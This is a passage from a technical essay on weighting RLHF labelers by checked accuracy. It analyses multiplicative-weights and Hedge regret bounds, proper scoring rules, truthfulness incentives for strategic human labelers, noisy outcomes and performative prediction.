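| B | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.968 | 34.1% | 0.197 | 17.8% |
| C | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.872 | 30.7% | 0.001 | 0.1% |

If the labelers gave the same three reports again after one round, the pooled report would rise only from 0.57 to 0.58. After fifty rounds, it would be 0.85. The system's total regret over the fifty rounds is about 2.6, compared with 8.9 for equal averaging. Most of the system's regret comes from the early rounds, when B and C still have a lot of influence.

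The rule is much older than RLHF. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, call it the multiplicative weights update and set it beside a close relative called Hedge, which uses an exponential:

$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t \, e^{-\eta L_i^t}$$

For small errors, the linear update and Hedge are almost the same, since $e^{-x}$ is close to $1-x$. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.2, Hedge would give A 81.6% of the influence after fifty rounds instead of 82.1%. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, traces Hedge to work by Vovk in 1990 and by Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994. Hao and Duan's contribution is to apply the linear update to labelers in RLHF and to show that, unlike Hedge, it suits labelers who want weight.

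### Why regret grows only with the square root of T

Hao and Duan prove that the system's regret under the linear rule is at most

$$R(T) \le 3\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}} \qquad \text{with step size} \qquad \alpha = \frac{2}{3}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{T}}$$

The proof tracks the sum of all the weights, written $W_t$ in round $t$, which starts at N. The sum falls fast when labelers with influence make large errors. But it cannot fall below the weight of the best labeler, which falls slowly. These two facts limit how much worse the system can do than the best labeler.

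1. **A lower bound on the final sum.** Write $L_*^t$ for the best labeler's error in round $t$. That labeler's final weight is the product of the factors $1 - \alpha L_*^t$. For any $x$ between 0 and 1/2, $\ln(1-x)$ is at least $-x - x^2$, and no squared error exceeds 1, so

$$\ln \frac{W_{T+1}}{W_1} \ge -\alpha \sum_{t=1}^T L_*^t - \alpha^2 T - \ln N$$

2. **An upper bound on the final sum.** In each round, the sum shrinks by the factor $1 - \alpha \bar L^t$, where $\bar L^t$ is the labelers' average error, weighted by influence share. Hao and Duan show that the logarithm of this factor is at most $-\alpha \bar L^t + \alpha^2/8$. Adding up the rounds gives

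$$\ln \frac{W_{T+1}}{W_1} \le -\alpha \sum_{t=1}^T \bar L^t + \frac{\alpha^2 T}{8}$$

3. **Combining them.** The lower bound cannot exceed the upper bound. Rearranging and dividing by $\alpha$ leaves

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \bar L^t - \sum_{t=1}^T L_*^t \le \frac{\ln N}{\alpha} + \frac{9\alpha T}{8}$$

4. **Choosing the step size.** The right-hand side is smallest when its two terms are equal, which gives the step size and the bound stated above.

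5. **From the average error to the pooled report.** Squared error is convex, so the error of a weighted average of reports is never larger than the weighted average of their errors. The system's total loss is therefore at most the sum of the $\bar L^t$, and the bound applies to its regret.

The two terms in step 3 reflect opposite mistakes. The first, $\ln N / \alpha$, comes from learning too slowly and is large when the step size is small. The second comes from overreacting and grows with the step size. An honest labeler who correctly reports a probability of 0.9 will still have a squared error of 0.81 one time in ten, and a large step size penalizes the labeler heavily for that bad luck.

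With five labelers and 100 rounds, the recommended step size is 0.12. With 1,000 rounds it drops to 0.04, because there is more time to gather evidence. With 100 labelers and 100 rounds it rises to 0.20. Hao and Duan explain that a larger panel may contain a more accurate labeler, so it makes sense to reduce the weights of inaccurate labelers faster.

The term $\alpha^2/8$ in step 2 of the proof is unnecessary, because $\ln(1-x)$ is never more than $-x$. Without it, the best step size is $\sqrt{\ln N / T}$ and the bound improves by about 6%, to $2\sqrt{T \ln N}$. Freeman and colleagues prove the same bound for a related rule of their own.

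The developer also has to know the number of rounds, T, in advance to set the step size. If T is open-ended, Freeman and colleagues point to a standard doubling trick, in which the developer runs the algorithm for a short horizon and restarts it with a horizon twice as long each time the current one ends. This multiplies the regret bound by a constant, but each restart discards what the system has learned about its labelers.

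### How many rounds the guarantee needs

A system that ignored its labelers and always answered 0.5 would have a squared error of exactly 0.25 on every pair. Since the best labeler's loss cannot be negative, its regret would be at most 0.25 per round. Hao and Duan's bound improves on this only if

$$3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}} < \frac{T}{4}, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad T > 72 \ln N$$

That means at least 116 rounds for five labelers and 332 for 100. Completing 116 weekly rounds would take more than two years, and Meta's data collection for Llama 2 had only 14 stages. With 14 rounds, the theorem does not rule out that the system does worse than always answering 0.5.

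The rule can perform well even when its guarantee is weak. In the example with A, B and C, regret after fifty rounds was 2.6, although the inequality in step 3 allows 16.7. The gap is wide because step 1 allows for a best labeler who is completely wrong in every round. If some labeler's average squared error is at most 0.1 in every round, the term $\alpha^2 T$ shrinks to a hundredth of its size, and the system can safely use a much larger step size. With five labelers, 100 rounds and a step size of 0.5, regret would then be at most 3.7. But the developer would need to know beforehand that the panel includes a labeler that accurate.

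With the recommended step size, the rule also shifts little influence over short horizons. If one of five labelers has an average squared error 0.1 lower than each of the other four, and the step size is the one Hao and Duan recommend for each horizon, that labeler's share of influence would rise from 20% to about 28% over 14 rounds, 45% over 100 and 92% over 1,000. A developer who ran the scheme for 14 rounds would therefore get a result fairly close to the equal averaging it is meant to replace.

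The checked outcomes may also be wrong, for example because a traffic sensor is faulty. Hao and Duan show that if each outcome is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, independently of everything else, the average regret per round rises by at most $2\epsilon$. This increase doesn't shrink with more rounds. An error rate of 5% could raise regret by as much as 0.1 per round, which is large compared with the loss of 0.25 from always answering 0.5.

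### Hedge and logarithmic regret

The square root of T is the usual rate for losses in general, and squared error allows a much better one. According to *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011), Hedge with a fixed step size of up to 1/2 has regret of at most

$$R(T) \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta}$$

With $\eta$ at 1/2, that is $2 \ln N$, however many rounds there are. For five labelers it is 3.2.

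The improvement comes from a property called exp-concavity. For reports and outcomes between 0 and 1, the function $e^{-\eta(q-p)^2}$ is concave in the report $q$ when $\eta$ is at most 1/2. The fraction of the total weight that remains after a round is then at most $e^{-\eta \times \text{system's error}}$. The best labeler's final weight is $e^{-\eta \times \text{total error}}$. Comparing the two totals, as in the earlier proof, leaves only the term $\ln N/\eta$. The bound has no term for overreacting, so the step size doesn't have to shrink as T grows.

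| Rounds, with five labelers | Bound for Hao and Duan's rule | Bound for always answering 0.5 | Bound for Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10.1 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 26.9 | 25 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 85 | 250 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 269 | 2,500 | 3.2 |

Hedge's guarantee becomes informative after 13 rounds instead of 116. *Online Aggregation of Probability Forecasts with Confidence* (2021) replaces the weighted average with a different pooling formula. This formula permits a step size of 2, which cuts the bound further, to $\frac{1}{2}\ln N$, or 0.8 for five labelers.

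These bounds rely on errors being limited. *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* (2025) gives the general bound for squared error as $2 \ln N$ times the largest squared error that occurs, and notes that this maximum must be known beforehand. That isn't a problem for probabilities and 0-or-1 outcomes, because their squared error can't exceed 1.

The linear rule cannot match this with a fixed step size, because it penalizes erratic labelers more than steady ones with the same total error. Suppose A always reports 0 or 1 and is wrong one time in five, for an average squared error of 0.20. B always reports something in between and has a squared error of 0.21 every time. With a step size of 0.2, five rounds multiply A's weight by 0.800 and B's by 0.807. B gradually gains almost all the weight, although A is slightly better, and regret then grows by about 0.01 per round indefinitely. Under Hedge, a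 labeler's weight depends only on their total error, so A ends up with more weight. A smaller step size reduces the linear rule's bias, which is why Hao and Duan's step size has to shrink as the horizon lengthens.

Hedge is therefore the better choice for accuracy when labelers are honest. Hao and Duan prefer the linear rule because Hedge can reward exaggeration.

### Newcomers and changes in accuracy

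A record that builds up over many rounds becomes hard to overturn. In their 2026 paper, Hao and Duan address this with a bound on how long a more accurate newcomer needs to overtake an established labeler. If the established labeler has weight $w_k$ when the newcomer arrives with a smaller weight $w_i$, and the newcomer's expected squared error is lower by at least $\Delta$ in every later round, the newcomer's expected weight catches up within

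$$\tau \le \left\lceil \frac{\ln(w_k / w_i)}{\alpha \Delta} \right\rceil \text{ rounds}$$

Each round multiplies the ratio of the two labelers' expected weights by at least $e^{\alpha\Delta}$ in the newcomer's favor, so the number of rounds needed to overcome a lead grows only with the logarithm of that lead. A hundredfold lead takes only twice as long to overcome as a tenfold one.

Hao and Duan conclude that the mechanism adapts quickly, but catching up can be slow. With five labelers, 100 rounds, a weight ratio of 10 and an accuracy gap of 0.1, the step size is about 0.12 and the bound is 2.303 / (0.1196 × 0.1), or 193 rounds. The process would end long before the newcomer caught up. The bound is again only slightly pessimistic, since catching up takes 190 rounds if the newcomer's error is 0.1 and the established labeler's is 0.2. A longer horizon helps, although it also lowers the step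 size, which raises the bound. With 1,000 rounds, the bound is 609. The bound fits within the horizon only if the horizon is at least 371 rounds and the newcomer is there from the start.

Hao and Duan also stress that the bound doesn't depend on how long the established labeler has been there. This is true for a given ratio of weights, but large ratios come from long tenure. If one labeler has been more accurate than another by 0.1 for 300 rounds and the gap then reverses, the second needs about 300 more rounds to catch up. Hao and Duan cite their simulations as evidence of responsiveness, but all the simulated labelers start with equal weights, so none has to overcome another's head start.

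The developer must choose a starting weight for a true newcomer. Everyone in the original panel starts with a weight of 1, and weights can only fall. After 50 rounds with an average error of 0.1 and a step size of 0.12, an established labeler has a weight of 0.55. A newcomer who started at 1 would have almost twice that labeler's influence before answering any questions. Starting newcomers at the panel's average weight would avoid this.

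Hedge has an advantage here too, because it can keep a large step size. With a step size of 1/2, the newcomer in the example would catch up in 47 rounds. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) shows that the system's regret relative to a labeler who starts with influence share $s$ is at most $\frac{1}{\eta} \ln \frac{1}{s}$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If the labeler starts with 1% of the influence and the step size is 1/2, this bound is 9.2 in total, however long the process runs.

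Even Hedge's guarantee compares the system with the wrong standard if the best labeler changes several times, because no single labeler does well throughout. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) describes the usual remedy, the fixed-share update that Herbster and Warmuth introduced in 1998. After each round, the system divides a small fraction of the total weight equally among all the labelers, so no labeler's weight falls so low that it takes hundreds of rounds to recover. The guarantee then compares the system with the best sequence of labelers that switches at most $m$ times. For losses such as squared error, regret against this more demanding standard is of order $m \ln(NT)$.

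### Whether the best single labeler is the right target

All these guarantees compare the system with a single labeler. This fits the stated aim of Hao and Duan's 2026 paper for factual questions, which is to identify the most accurate labeler and discard the others "with vanishing weights". That aim is reasonable, since a labeler who keeps getting the facts wrong has no claim to influence the result.

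The 2024 paper uses the same rule and standard but assumes that labelers have "diverse preferences". Suppose 60% of customers prefer brisk replies and 40% prefer warm ones, and the checked outcome for each pair is one customer's choice. Three of the five labelers like brisk replies and two like warm ones. Each assumes that customers share their taste and assigns a probability of 0.9 to the customer choosing the reply they like. The expected squared error is 0.33 for the labelers who like brisk replies and 0.49 for those who like warm ones. After 100 rounds with the recommended step size, the combined influence of the two who like warm replies has fallen from 40% to about 8% of the total.

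The system also becomes less accurate. With equal weights, the pooled probability that a customer prefers the brisk reply was 0.58, close to the true 0.60. Reweighting raises it to 0.83 and increases the expected squared error from 0.24 to about 0.29. The rule has moved the system towards the best labeler, although the equal-weight combination was more accurate than any single labeler. The regret guarantee still holds, because the new error is below the best labeler's 0.33.

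This can happen with factual questions too, because concentrating the weight on one labeler loses the benefit of averaging independent errors. The damage is limited if the labelers are equally skilled, because with the recommended step size, luck alone doesn't drive their weights far apart within the horizon. The damage is greater when one labeler is somewhat better than the rest, because the weight moves steadily to that person even if the others could still correct some of that person's mistakes.

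### Learning a committee instead

In *Online Mixture of Experts*, Liu and Etesami (2025) make this objection to the classical algorithms and instead measure regret against the best way of combining labelers by vote. Their labelers are language models answering questions, and after each round the system learns which of them were right.

If there are two possible answers and errors are independent, the best combination is known. A labeler who is right with probability $p$ should get a voting weight of

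$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

These are the same log-odds that expectation-maximization uses to combine labels, but here the accuracies come from checked outcomes instead of agreement. Suppose A is right 90% of the time and four others are each right 70% of the time. A's vote has a weight of 2.20 and the others have 0.85 each, so A prevails unless all four disagree. The weighted vote is right 91.7% of the time, compared with 90% for A alone and 89.0% for a simple majority. A rule that moves all the influence to A would therefore be 1.7 points less accurate than the weighted vote.

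The gain depends on the labelers making errors independently. If the other four always make the same mistakes, they always outvote A, and the system is right only 70% of the time. Liu and Etesami write that their guarantees hold even when labelers' errors are correlated, because the algorithms use only each labeler's individual accuracy. That seems wrong, since this example shows that individual accuracies don't determine how often a committee is right.

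The first of their two algorithms, successive expert elimination, gives every member of the committee one vote and learns whom to exclude. It starts with everyone and keeps a confidence interval around each labeler's accuracy. When one interval lies entirely below another, the algorithm checks whether the committee would do better without the weaker labelers, and if so removes them. This check is manageable because the best committee always consists of the most accurate K labelers for some K. With 20 labelers there are therefore only 20 candidates, not over a million. Regret grows in proportion to

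$$\frac{N \ln T}{\tilde\epsilon^{\,2}}$$

where $\tilde\epsilon$ is the smallest difference in accuracy between any two labelers. The logarithm is attractive, but the denominator can be tiny. To be 95% sure of separating two labelers whose accuracies differ by five percentage points, the paper's formula requires about 14,000 checked answers from each.

The second algorithm, weighted majority voting, learns voting weights. In each round it estimates every labeler's accuracy, adds a margin for uncertainty, and computes the best weights as if these optimistic figures were true. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{NT \ln T}$ under an assumption about how sensitive the panel's accuracy is to errors in the estimates. Without that assumption, the proved bound has an extra factor of $2^N$. The computation must also cover every pattern of right and wrong answers, which means 32 patterns for five labelers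 and more than a million for 20. Liu and Etesami acknowledge that the computation could become too complex for large panels.

In simulations with independent labelers, committees can do far better than individuals. The most accurate of 20 simulated labelers was right 91% of the time, the best committee of nine would have been right 99.2% of the time, and the elimination algorithm reached 98.0%. With real language models the benefit mostly disappeared:

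| Task | Best single model | Best committee | Accuracy the algorithm reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, nine models | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Common-sense questions, five models | 78.9% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Yes-or-no questions, five models | 71.6% | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| Yes-or-no questions, nine models | 71.6% | 76.3% | 67.5% |

In mathematics, the best model was so far ahead that combining it with the others did not help. The two-point gain on common-sense questions may not be real, because the 78.9% from the separate test of individual models is probably a little low. In another run on the same task, the best committee was a single model, and it also scored 81.0%. In the last row, the algorithm had at most 1,000 rounds and did worse than the best single model.

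Human labelers may differ from one another in more useful ways than these models do, in which case a committee would gain more. But the method takes votes, not probabilities, so a labeler can't express doubt. Liu and Etesami also assume that the votes are honest, and do not analyze strategic labelers. Each labeler's voting weight depends on their estimated accuracy, so labelers who want influence would have a reason to pick the response they think is more likely to be right, which is the honest vote when there are only two options and the outcome is a matter of fact.

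## Scoring reports so that the truth earns the most weight

A system can learn who is accurate only if labelers report what they believe, and some weighting rules pay them not to. One is the threshold rule described earlier, which Hao and Duan give as a warning. A labeler who believes that the first response is better with probability 0.6 has these options under it:

| Report | Weight if the first response is better | Weight if it isn't | Expected weight |
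|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Between 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 or more | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

The honest report of 0.6 earns less than a report of 0.1, which favors the response the labeler thinks is probably worse. Anyone whose belief is above one half does best by reporting at least 0.8, so the system could not distinguish a slight preference from near certainty.

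### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is *proper* if nobody can expect a better score by reporting something other than their belief. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score. Squared error, which forecasters call the Brier score, is strictly proper. For a labeler with belief $b$ who reports $q$, the expected squared error is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[\text{error}] &= b(1-q)^2 + (1-b)q^2 \\
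&= (q-b)^2 + b(1-b)
\end{aligned}
$$

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only when $q = b$. A labeler whose belief is 0.7 expects an error of 0.21 from an honest report and 0.2725 from a report of 0.95. This expectation is based on the labeler's own belief, so honest reporting looks best to them even if that belief is badly wrong.

Absolute error is not proper. A labeler with belief $b$ who reports $q$ has an expected absolute error of $b + (1-2b)q$. This is linear in $q$, so the best report is always 0 or 1 unless the belief is exactly one half. The labeler who believes 0.7 expects an absolute error of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1.

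Forecasting tournaments have used proper scoring rules for years. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but it has no lower limit. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and no positive weight can correspond to that score.

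### From one score to many rounds of weight

Hao and Duan's rule multiplies each weight by one minus the step size times the squared error. Substituting the expected squared error gives the labeler's expected next weight when a round has one pair:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w_i^{t+1}\big] = w_i^t\,\big[\,1 - \alpha (q-b)^2 - \alpha\, b(1-b)\,\big]$$

A labeler's expected score is largest when the report equals the labeler's belief. The same holds for a batch, because the rule averages the errors over the pairs, and the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. A labeler therefore can't gain by lying on one pair to make up for another, even if the outcomes within the batch are related.

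A labeler's weight in a later round is the product of all the factors so far. If outcomes are independent across rounds, the expected weight is the product of the expected factors. Honesty maximizes each expected factor, so it also maximizes the expected weight in every later round, and therefore the sum of those expected weights. The calculation doesn't involve other labelers' reports, so honesty is best whatever they do. This isn't true when labelers are weighted by their agreement with one another.

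With a step size of 0.12, the labeler who believes 0.7 keeps an expected 97.5% of their weight after reporting honestly and 96.7% after reporting 0.95. The difference is small for one round, but someone who exaggerated this much for 100 rounds would end with less than half the expected weight of an honest labeler. Reporting 0.75 instead of 0.7 reduces the expected next weight by only 0.03%, so labelers have little incentive to work out whether they believe 0.7 or 0.75.

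### The general result from 2017

Roughgarden and Schrijvers had already proved that this update is truthful in a 2017 paper. They considered every rule that multiplies a labeler's weight by a positive function of the report and the outcome, and showed that honesty maximizes the expected next weight exactly when that function is a proper scoring rule. The linear update with squared error is one of their examples. Hao and Duan cite the paper for the wet bias, and their own proof repeats its calculation in RLHF terms.

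The general result lets a developer use any bounded, strictly proper score, not just the single rule, once the score has been rescaled to stay positive. It also explains why the update needs to be linear in the loss if the loss is what gives labelers a reason to report honestly. With a linear update, the report that minimizes a labeler's expected loss also maximizes their expected weight, whereas with a nonlinear update a different report can maximize the weight. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) describes restricting attention to linear updates as a simple way to guarantee truthfulness.

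Roughgarden and Schrijvers found that proper scoring rules also deter collusion. A group of labelers that cares about its total weight does best when every member is honest, because each member's expected weight depends only on their own report. This is an advantage over rewarding agreement, where a shared shortcut can earn more than careful reading. The result does not cover groups that want to steer the pooled report.

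### Why absolute error is harder

Squared error makes the design easy because the loss to be minimized is also a proper score. Some other losses, such as absolute error, are not proper. Roughgarden and Schrijvers note that FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters mainly by absolute error. In their example, one expert believes 0.49 and another believes 1. If the system updates weights by absolute error, the first expert reports 0. Together, the experts' beliefs clearly favor an outcome of 1, but the system receives reports of 0 and 1.

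Updating weights by squared error while still judging the system by absolute error restores the incentive to report honestly, but it can give unequal weights to labelers whose absolute errors are equal. Suppose labeler A always reports 0.5, while B and C give opposite answers with complete certainty and take turns being right. After 100 rounds, each has a total absolute error of 50, but A's total squared error is 25 while B and C have 50 each. With a step size of 0.1, A's weight is now 0.080 and the others' weights are about 0.005.

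Now suppose A becomes certain and wrong, B becomes certain and right, and C reports 0.5. A's head start keeps the pooled report on the wrong side for another 26 rounds. B's total absolute error is still 50, but the system's is more than 63. Doubling the length of both phases roughly doubles the gap, so regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers proved that some such example exists for every strictly proper rule, since a strictly proper rule must reward a labeler who believes 0.5 for reporting 0.5. They also proved, under mild technical conditions, that updates that don't make truthful reporting optimal fail too. A system can bring its average absolute loss down to that of the best expert when experts are honest, but no algorithm of this kind can guarantee this when experts want weight. Their best truthful algorithm guarantees a total loss of at most 2.62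 times the best expert's, apart from a term that becomes negligible over many rounds.

These are worst cases, and truthful rules did much better in the paper's simulations. Ten simulated experts switched at random between being well informed and badly informed. After 10,000 rounds, the truthful rules had a total loss about 2% above the best expert's. The absolute-error rule encourages experts to exaggerate, and when they did, its total loss leveled off between 15% and 20% above the best expert's. The choice among truthful rules made little difference.

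The distinction matters for RLHF because ordinary DPO takes a winner and a loser as input. If the developer picks the winner at random using the pooled probability, the chance of picking the wrong one equals the pooled report's absolute error. If the developer rounds the pooled probability instead, each wrong winner counts as an error of 1. Hao and Duan's guarantee covers the squared error of the pooled probability and does not extend to either procedure.

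### How much Hedge rewards exaggeration

The squared error $L$ is proper, but Hedge's multiplier $e^{-\eta L}$ isn't, because each further increase in error lowers it by less. A labeler therefore gains expected weight by reporting something more extreme than their belief, a gamble that usually brings a small error and occasionally a large one.

Hao and Duan prove in the 2026 paper that the honest report never maximizes the expected weight under Hedge if the belief is anything other than 0, 0.5 or 1. They don't calculate how large the exaggeration would be. Setting the derivative in their proof to zero gives a condition for the best report $q$ in a round with one pair:

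$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{b}{1-b} + \eta\,(2q-1)$$

The last term is the distortion. It pushes the report away from 0.5 and vanishes as the step size goes to zero. For a labeler who believes 0.7, the results are:

| Step size | Best report | Gain in expected next weight over honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.1% |
| 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.001% |

At the step size of 0.12 that Hao and Duan recommend for five labelers and 100 rounds, the labeler would have to solve an equation to gain a thousandth of a percent by misreporting. The incentive to misreport is even weaker with several pairs per round, because Hedge applies the step size to the average error. With 20 pairs whose outcomes are independent, the best report at the same step size is 0.7005.

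*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for forecasting competitions. It proves that a common family of algorithms, which includes Hedge, is approximately truthful, and describes popular learning algorithms as "essentially already robust" to this kind of strategic behavior.

Hedge may therefore be the better choice even when labelers are strategic. Its strongest regret guarantee uses a step size of 0.5. If labelers' beliefs are well calibrated, their exaggeration at that setting adds less than 0.003 to the expected squared error per pair, or less than 30 over 10,000 rounds. Hedge's regret bound for five labelers adds another 3.2. The total is far below the bound of 269 that Hao and Duan prove for their truthful rule over the same period. These are upper limits rather than predictions, but they suggest that the linear rule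 loses more accuracy from its small step size than it gains from being exactly truthful.

Exact truthfulness has a practical advantage: a developer can simply tell labelers that honest reporting is their best strategy. Freeman and colleagues point out that without this property, labelers must work out how the algorithm and the other labelers will behave before deciding what to report.

### When the check itself can be wrong

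Errors in the checked outcomes raise the system's regret, and they also change which report is best. Suppose a faulty sensor or a corrupted signal reverses each outcome with probability $\epsilon$. The labeler's score now depends on the recorded outcome, so the best report is the probability that the record will show a 1:

$$(1-\epsilon)\,b + \epsilon\,(1-b) = (1-2\epsilon)\,b + \epsilon$$

With 10% of outcomes reversed, a labeler who believes 0.9 should report 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.82. The shift is always towards 0.5 and equals $\epsilon\,|1-2b|$, where $\epsilon$ is the fraction of outcomes reversed and $b$ is the labeler's belief. It is therefore never more than $\epsilon$, and it is zero for a labeler who believes 0.5.

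Hao and Duan state that the total gain from shifting reports is at most of order $\epsilon^2\sqrt{T}$. Their proof adds up the immediate gain in weight from each report, but weight gained in one round carries over into all later rounds. One example is a labeler who is certain and right in all 100 rounds, with 10% of outcomes reversed and a step size of 0.12. Reporting 1 every time gives an expected total weight of 58.5, and reporting 0.9 gives 61.4. The gain is 2.9, or 5%, while the sum in the proof is at most 0.12. The incentive to shift reports is therefore stronger than the stated bound implies.

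The shading does little harm if the developer knows the error rate, because the formula can be run backwards. A report of 0.82 implies a belief of (0.82 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.9. Alternatively, the developer can correct the score and let labelers report their beliefs directly. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) develops scores that are strictly proper on average despite noise in the outcomes. For squared error and outcomes that are equally likely to be reversed in either direction, the corrected error is

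$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\times(\text{error against the record}) - \epsilon\times(\text{error against the opposite})}{1-2\epsilon}$$

For a report of 0.9 and an error rate of 10%, the corrected loss is −0.09 if the record shows 1 and 0.91 if it shows 0. When the true outcome is 1, the record is right nine times out of ten, so the average is 0.9 × (−0.09) + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.01, which equals the squared error without noise. The correction makes the loss vary more from round to round, and a wrong estimate of the error rate would bring back some of the distortion.

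### What labelers have to know and want

*Incentive-compatible Bandits* states that its experts know the learner's strategy, and Hao and Duan's model needs the same assumption. A labeler who doesn't know the rule, or suspects that the developer secretly rewards agreement, has no particular reason to follow the incentive.

The labeler must also want to maximize their expected absolute weight. Freeman and colleagues showed that the rule can reward lying if labelers care about their share of the total instead. Attitudes to risk matter even if labelers care about absolute weight. Suppose a labeler values every doubling of their weight equally, and so maximizes the expected logarithm of weight. Under the linear rule with a step size of 0.12, if this labeler's belief is 0.7, their best report is 0.69, which is slightly too cautious. Under Hedge, their best report is exactly 0.7, because the logarithm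 undoes the exponential. Which rule is truthful therefore depends on how labelers value weight, although at small step sizes the best report under either rule is close to the labeler's belief.

### Links between rounds

Independence across rounds matters much more. Hao and Duan use it explicitly in their proof about newcomers, and the truthfulness proof also needs it to go from one round to many. As an example of what can go wrong without it, suppose a labeler's roadside device shows congestion but may be broken, so the labeler believes there is congestion with probability 0.7. If the outcome confirms the reading, the device works, and the labeler expects a squared error of 0.01 in each later round. If not, the labeler will have to report 0.5 in every later round, with a squared error of 0.25 each time.

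Weight carried out of the first round is worth more if the device works, because less of it will drain away afterwards. Over 100 rounds with a step size of 0.12, a unit of weight after the first round is worth 93.4 in total if the device works and 31.7 if it doesn't. The labeler should count the two possibilities accordingly:

$$\frac{0.7 \times 93.4}{0.7 \times 93.4 + 0.3 \times 31.7} = 0.87$$

The best first report is therefore 0.87, a much larger exaggeration than Hedge would induce at the same step size. In general, labelers benefit from overstating the chance of outcomes that would suggest they will be more accurate in future. Such a link between outcomes and future accuracy is plausible whenever labelers are unsure of their own skill, which is what the system is trying to measure.

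The calculation also assumes that a labeler's reports don't affect future questions. In Hao and Duan's 2024 protocol, the model from the previous round writes the responses, so a report that changes the model can change what labelers judge next. Someone who is good at judging short answers could favor them now to face more of them later. With 100 rounds and a step size of 0.12, a labeler who always believes 0.7 expects an error of 0.21 when reporting truthfully. Reporting 0.95 on every pair in the first round would reduce their expected weight by 0.8%. They would recover that loss if the false reports lowered their expected error in later rounds by about 1%, from 0.21 to 0.208. A single labeler on a large panel may not be able to move the model even that much, or to predict which way it will move, but this is more plausible for a labeler who holds most of the weight.

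### Reports that change the outcome

Standard proper scoring rules also require that a report can't affect what it predicts. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. In one of their counterexamples, a navigation service predicts congestion on a road, but drivers may then avoid the road and make the prediction wrong.

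Hao and Duan's traffic example avoids the problem if labelers report on conditions in the recent past. The 2024 protocol is more exposed to it, because the outcomes come from customers who have already used the model trained on the pooled reports. Customers who get used to brisk replies may come to prefer them.

A simple model shows when this breaks the incentive. Suppose the outcome has a 0.5 probability of being 1 if the labeler reports 0.5, and any change in the report moves that probability by 80% as much. Reporting 0.5 is then accurate and has an expected squared error of 0.25. Reporting 1 raises the probability to 0.9 and lowers the expected error to 0.10. The labeler gains by making the outcome more predictable, even though the report is further from the true probability. In this model, manipulation lowers the expected error whenever the probability moves by more than half as much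 as the report.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that strictly proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructed a class of rules that avoids this. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that with two possible outcomes and a limit on the expert's influence, some scoring rules bring the best report as close to accurate as one likes, but that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Such a rule could therefore work for comparisons with a winner and a loser, but not for those that also allow ties. No single labeler on a panel of 50 is likely to shift customers' tastes much, so manipulation is mainly a concern when one labeler, or a group with the same interest, dominates the pooled report.

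### A forecast is not a preference

Even when every condition holds, the rule elicits only the labeler's probability that the checked outcome will be 1. The 2024 paper calls the labeler's private number a preference, then assumes that the labeler believes the outcome will be 1 with that same probability. This assumption fits questions with factual answers, because a belief about whether the road is congested is also a forecast of what the detectors will record. But a labeler's preference on a question of taste can differ from their forecast of the outcome.

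In the earlier example, 60% of customers prefer brisk replies. A labeler who knows this but strongly prefers warm replies might report their own taste, giving the brisk reply 0.1, for an expected squared error of 0.49. If they instead forecast the customers' choice and report 0.6, the expected error falls to 0.24. After 100 rounds with a step size of 0.12, a labeler who reported their taste would have about 4% of the expected weight of one who forecast the customers' choice. Labelers who understand customers equally well should therefore submit the same report whatever their own preferences, and the pooled report then contains no information about those preferences.

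Rewarding labelers for predicting customers' preferences may satisfy a developer who only wants to please customers, but it is a poor result for one who hired labelers for their judgment. For example, a physician may be 95% sure that the first of two medical answers is correct but expect only 30% of customers to prefer it, because the second is more reassuring. The truthful mechanism rewards the physician most for reporting 0.3, and training on that report pushes the model towards the answer the physician thinks is wrong. To get the physician's medical opinion, the developer would have to check the report against something that tracks medical accuracy, such as a later diagnosis or the verdict of a panel of specialists.

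## Labelers who compete for a share of influence over many rounds

The proof that the simple multiplicative rule is truthful assumes that labelers want a large weight in absolute terms. But a labeler's effect on the pooled report depends only on their influence share. A labeler whose weight falls by 10% loses no influence if everyone else's weight also falls by 10%, and gains some if the others' weights fall by 20%. Labelers who want influence should therefore care about the others' errors as well as their own.

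### Absolute or relative weight

The absolute version of the payoff comes from Roughgarden and Schrijvers. They mention that Bayarri and DeGroot studied experts seeking relative weight as early as 1989, but without any guarantee about the accuracy of the pooled forecast. Freeman and colleagues argued in 2020 that the relative version is more realistic, because reputations are mostly comparisons and doubling everyone's weight should make nobody better off.

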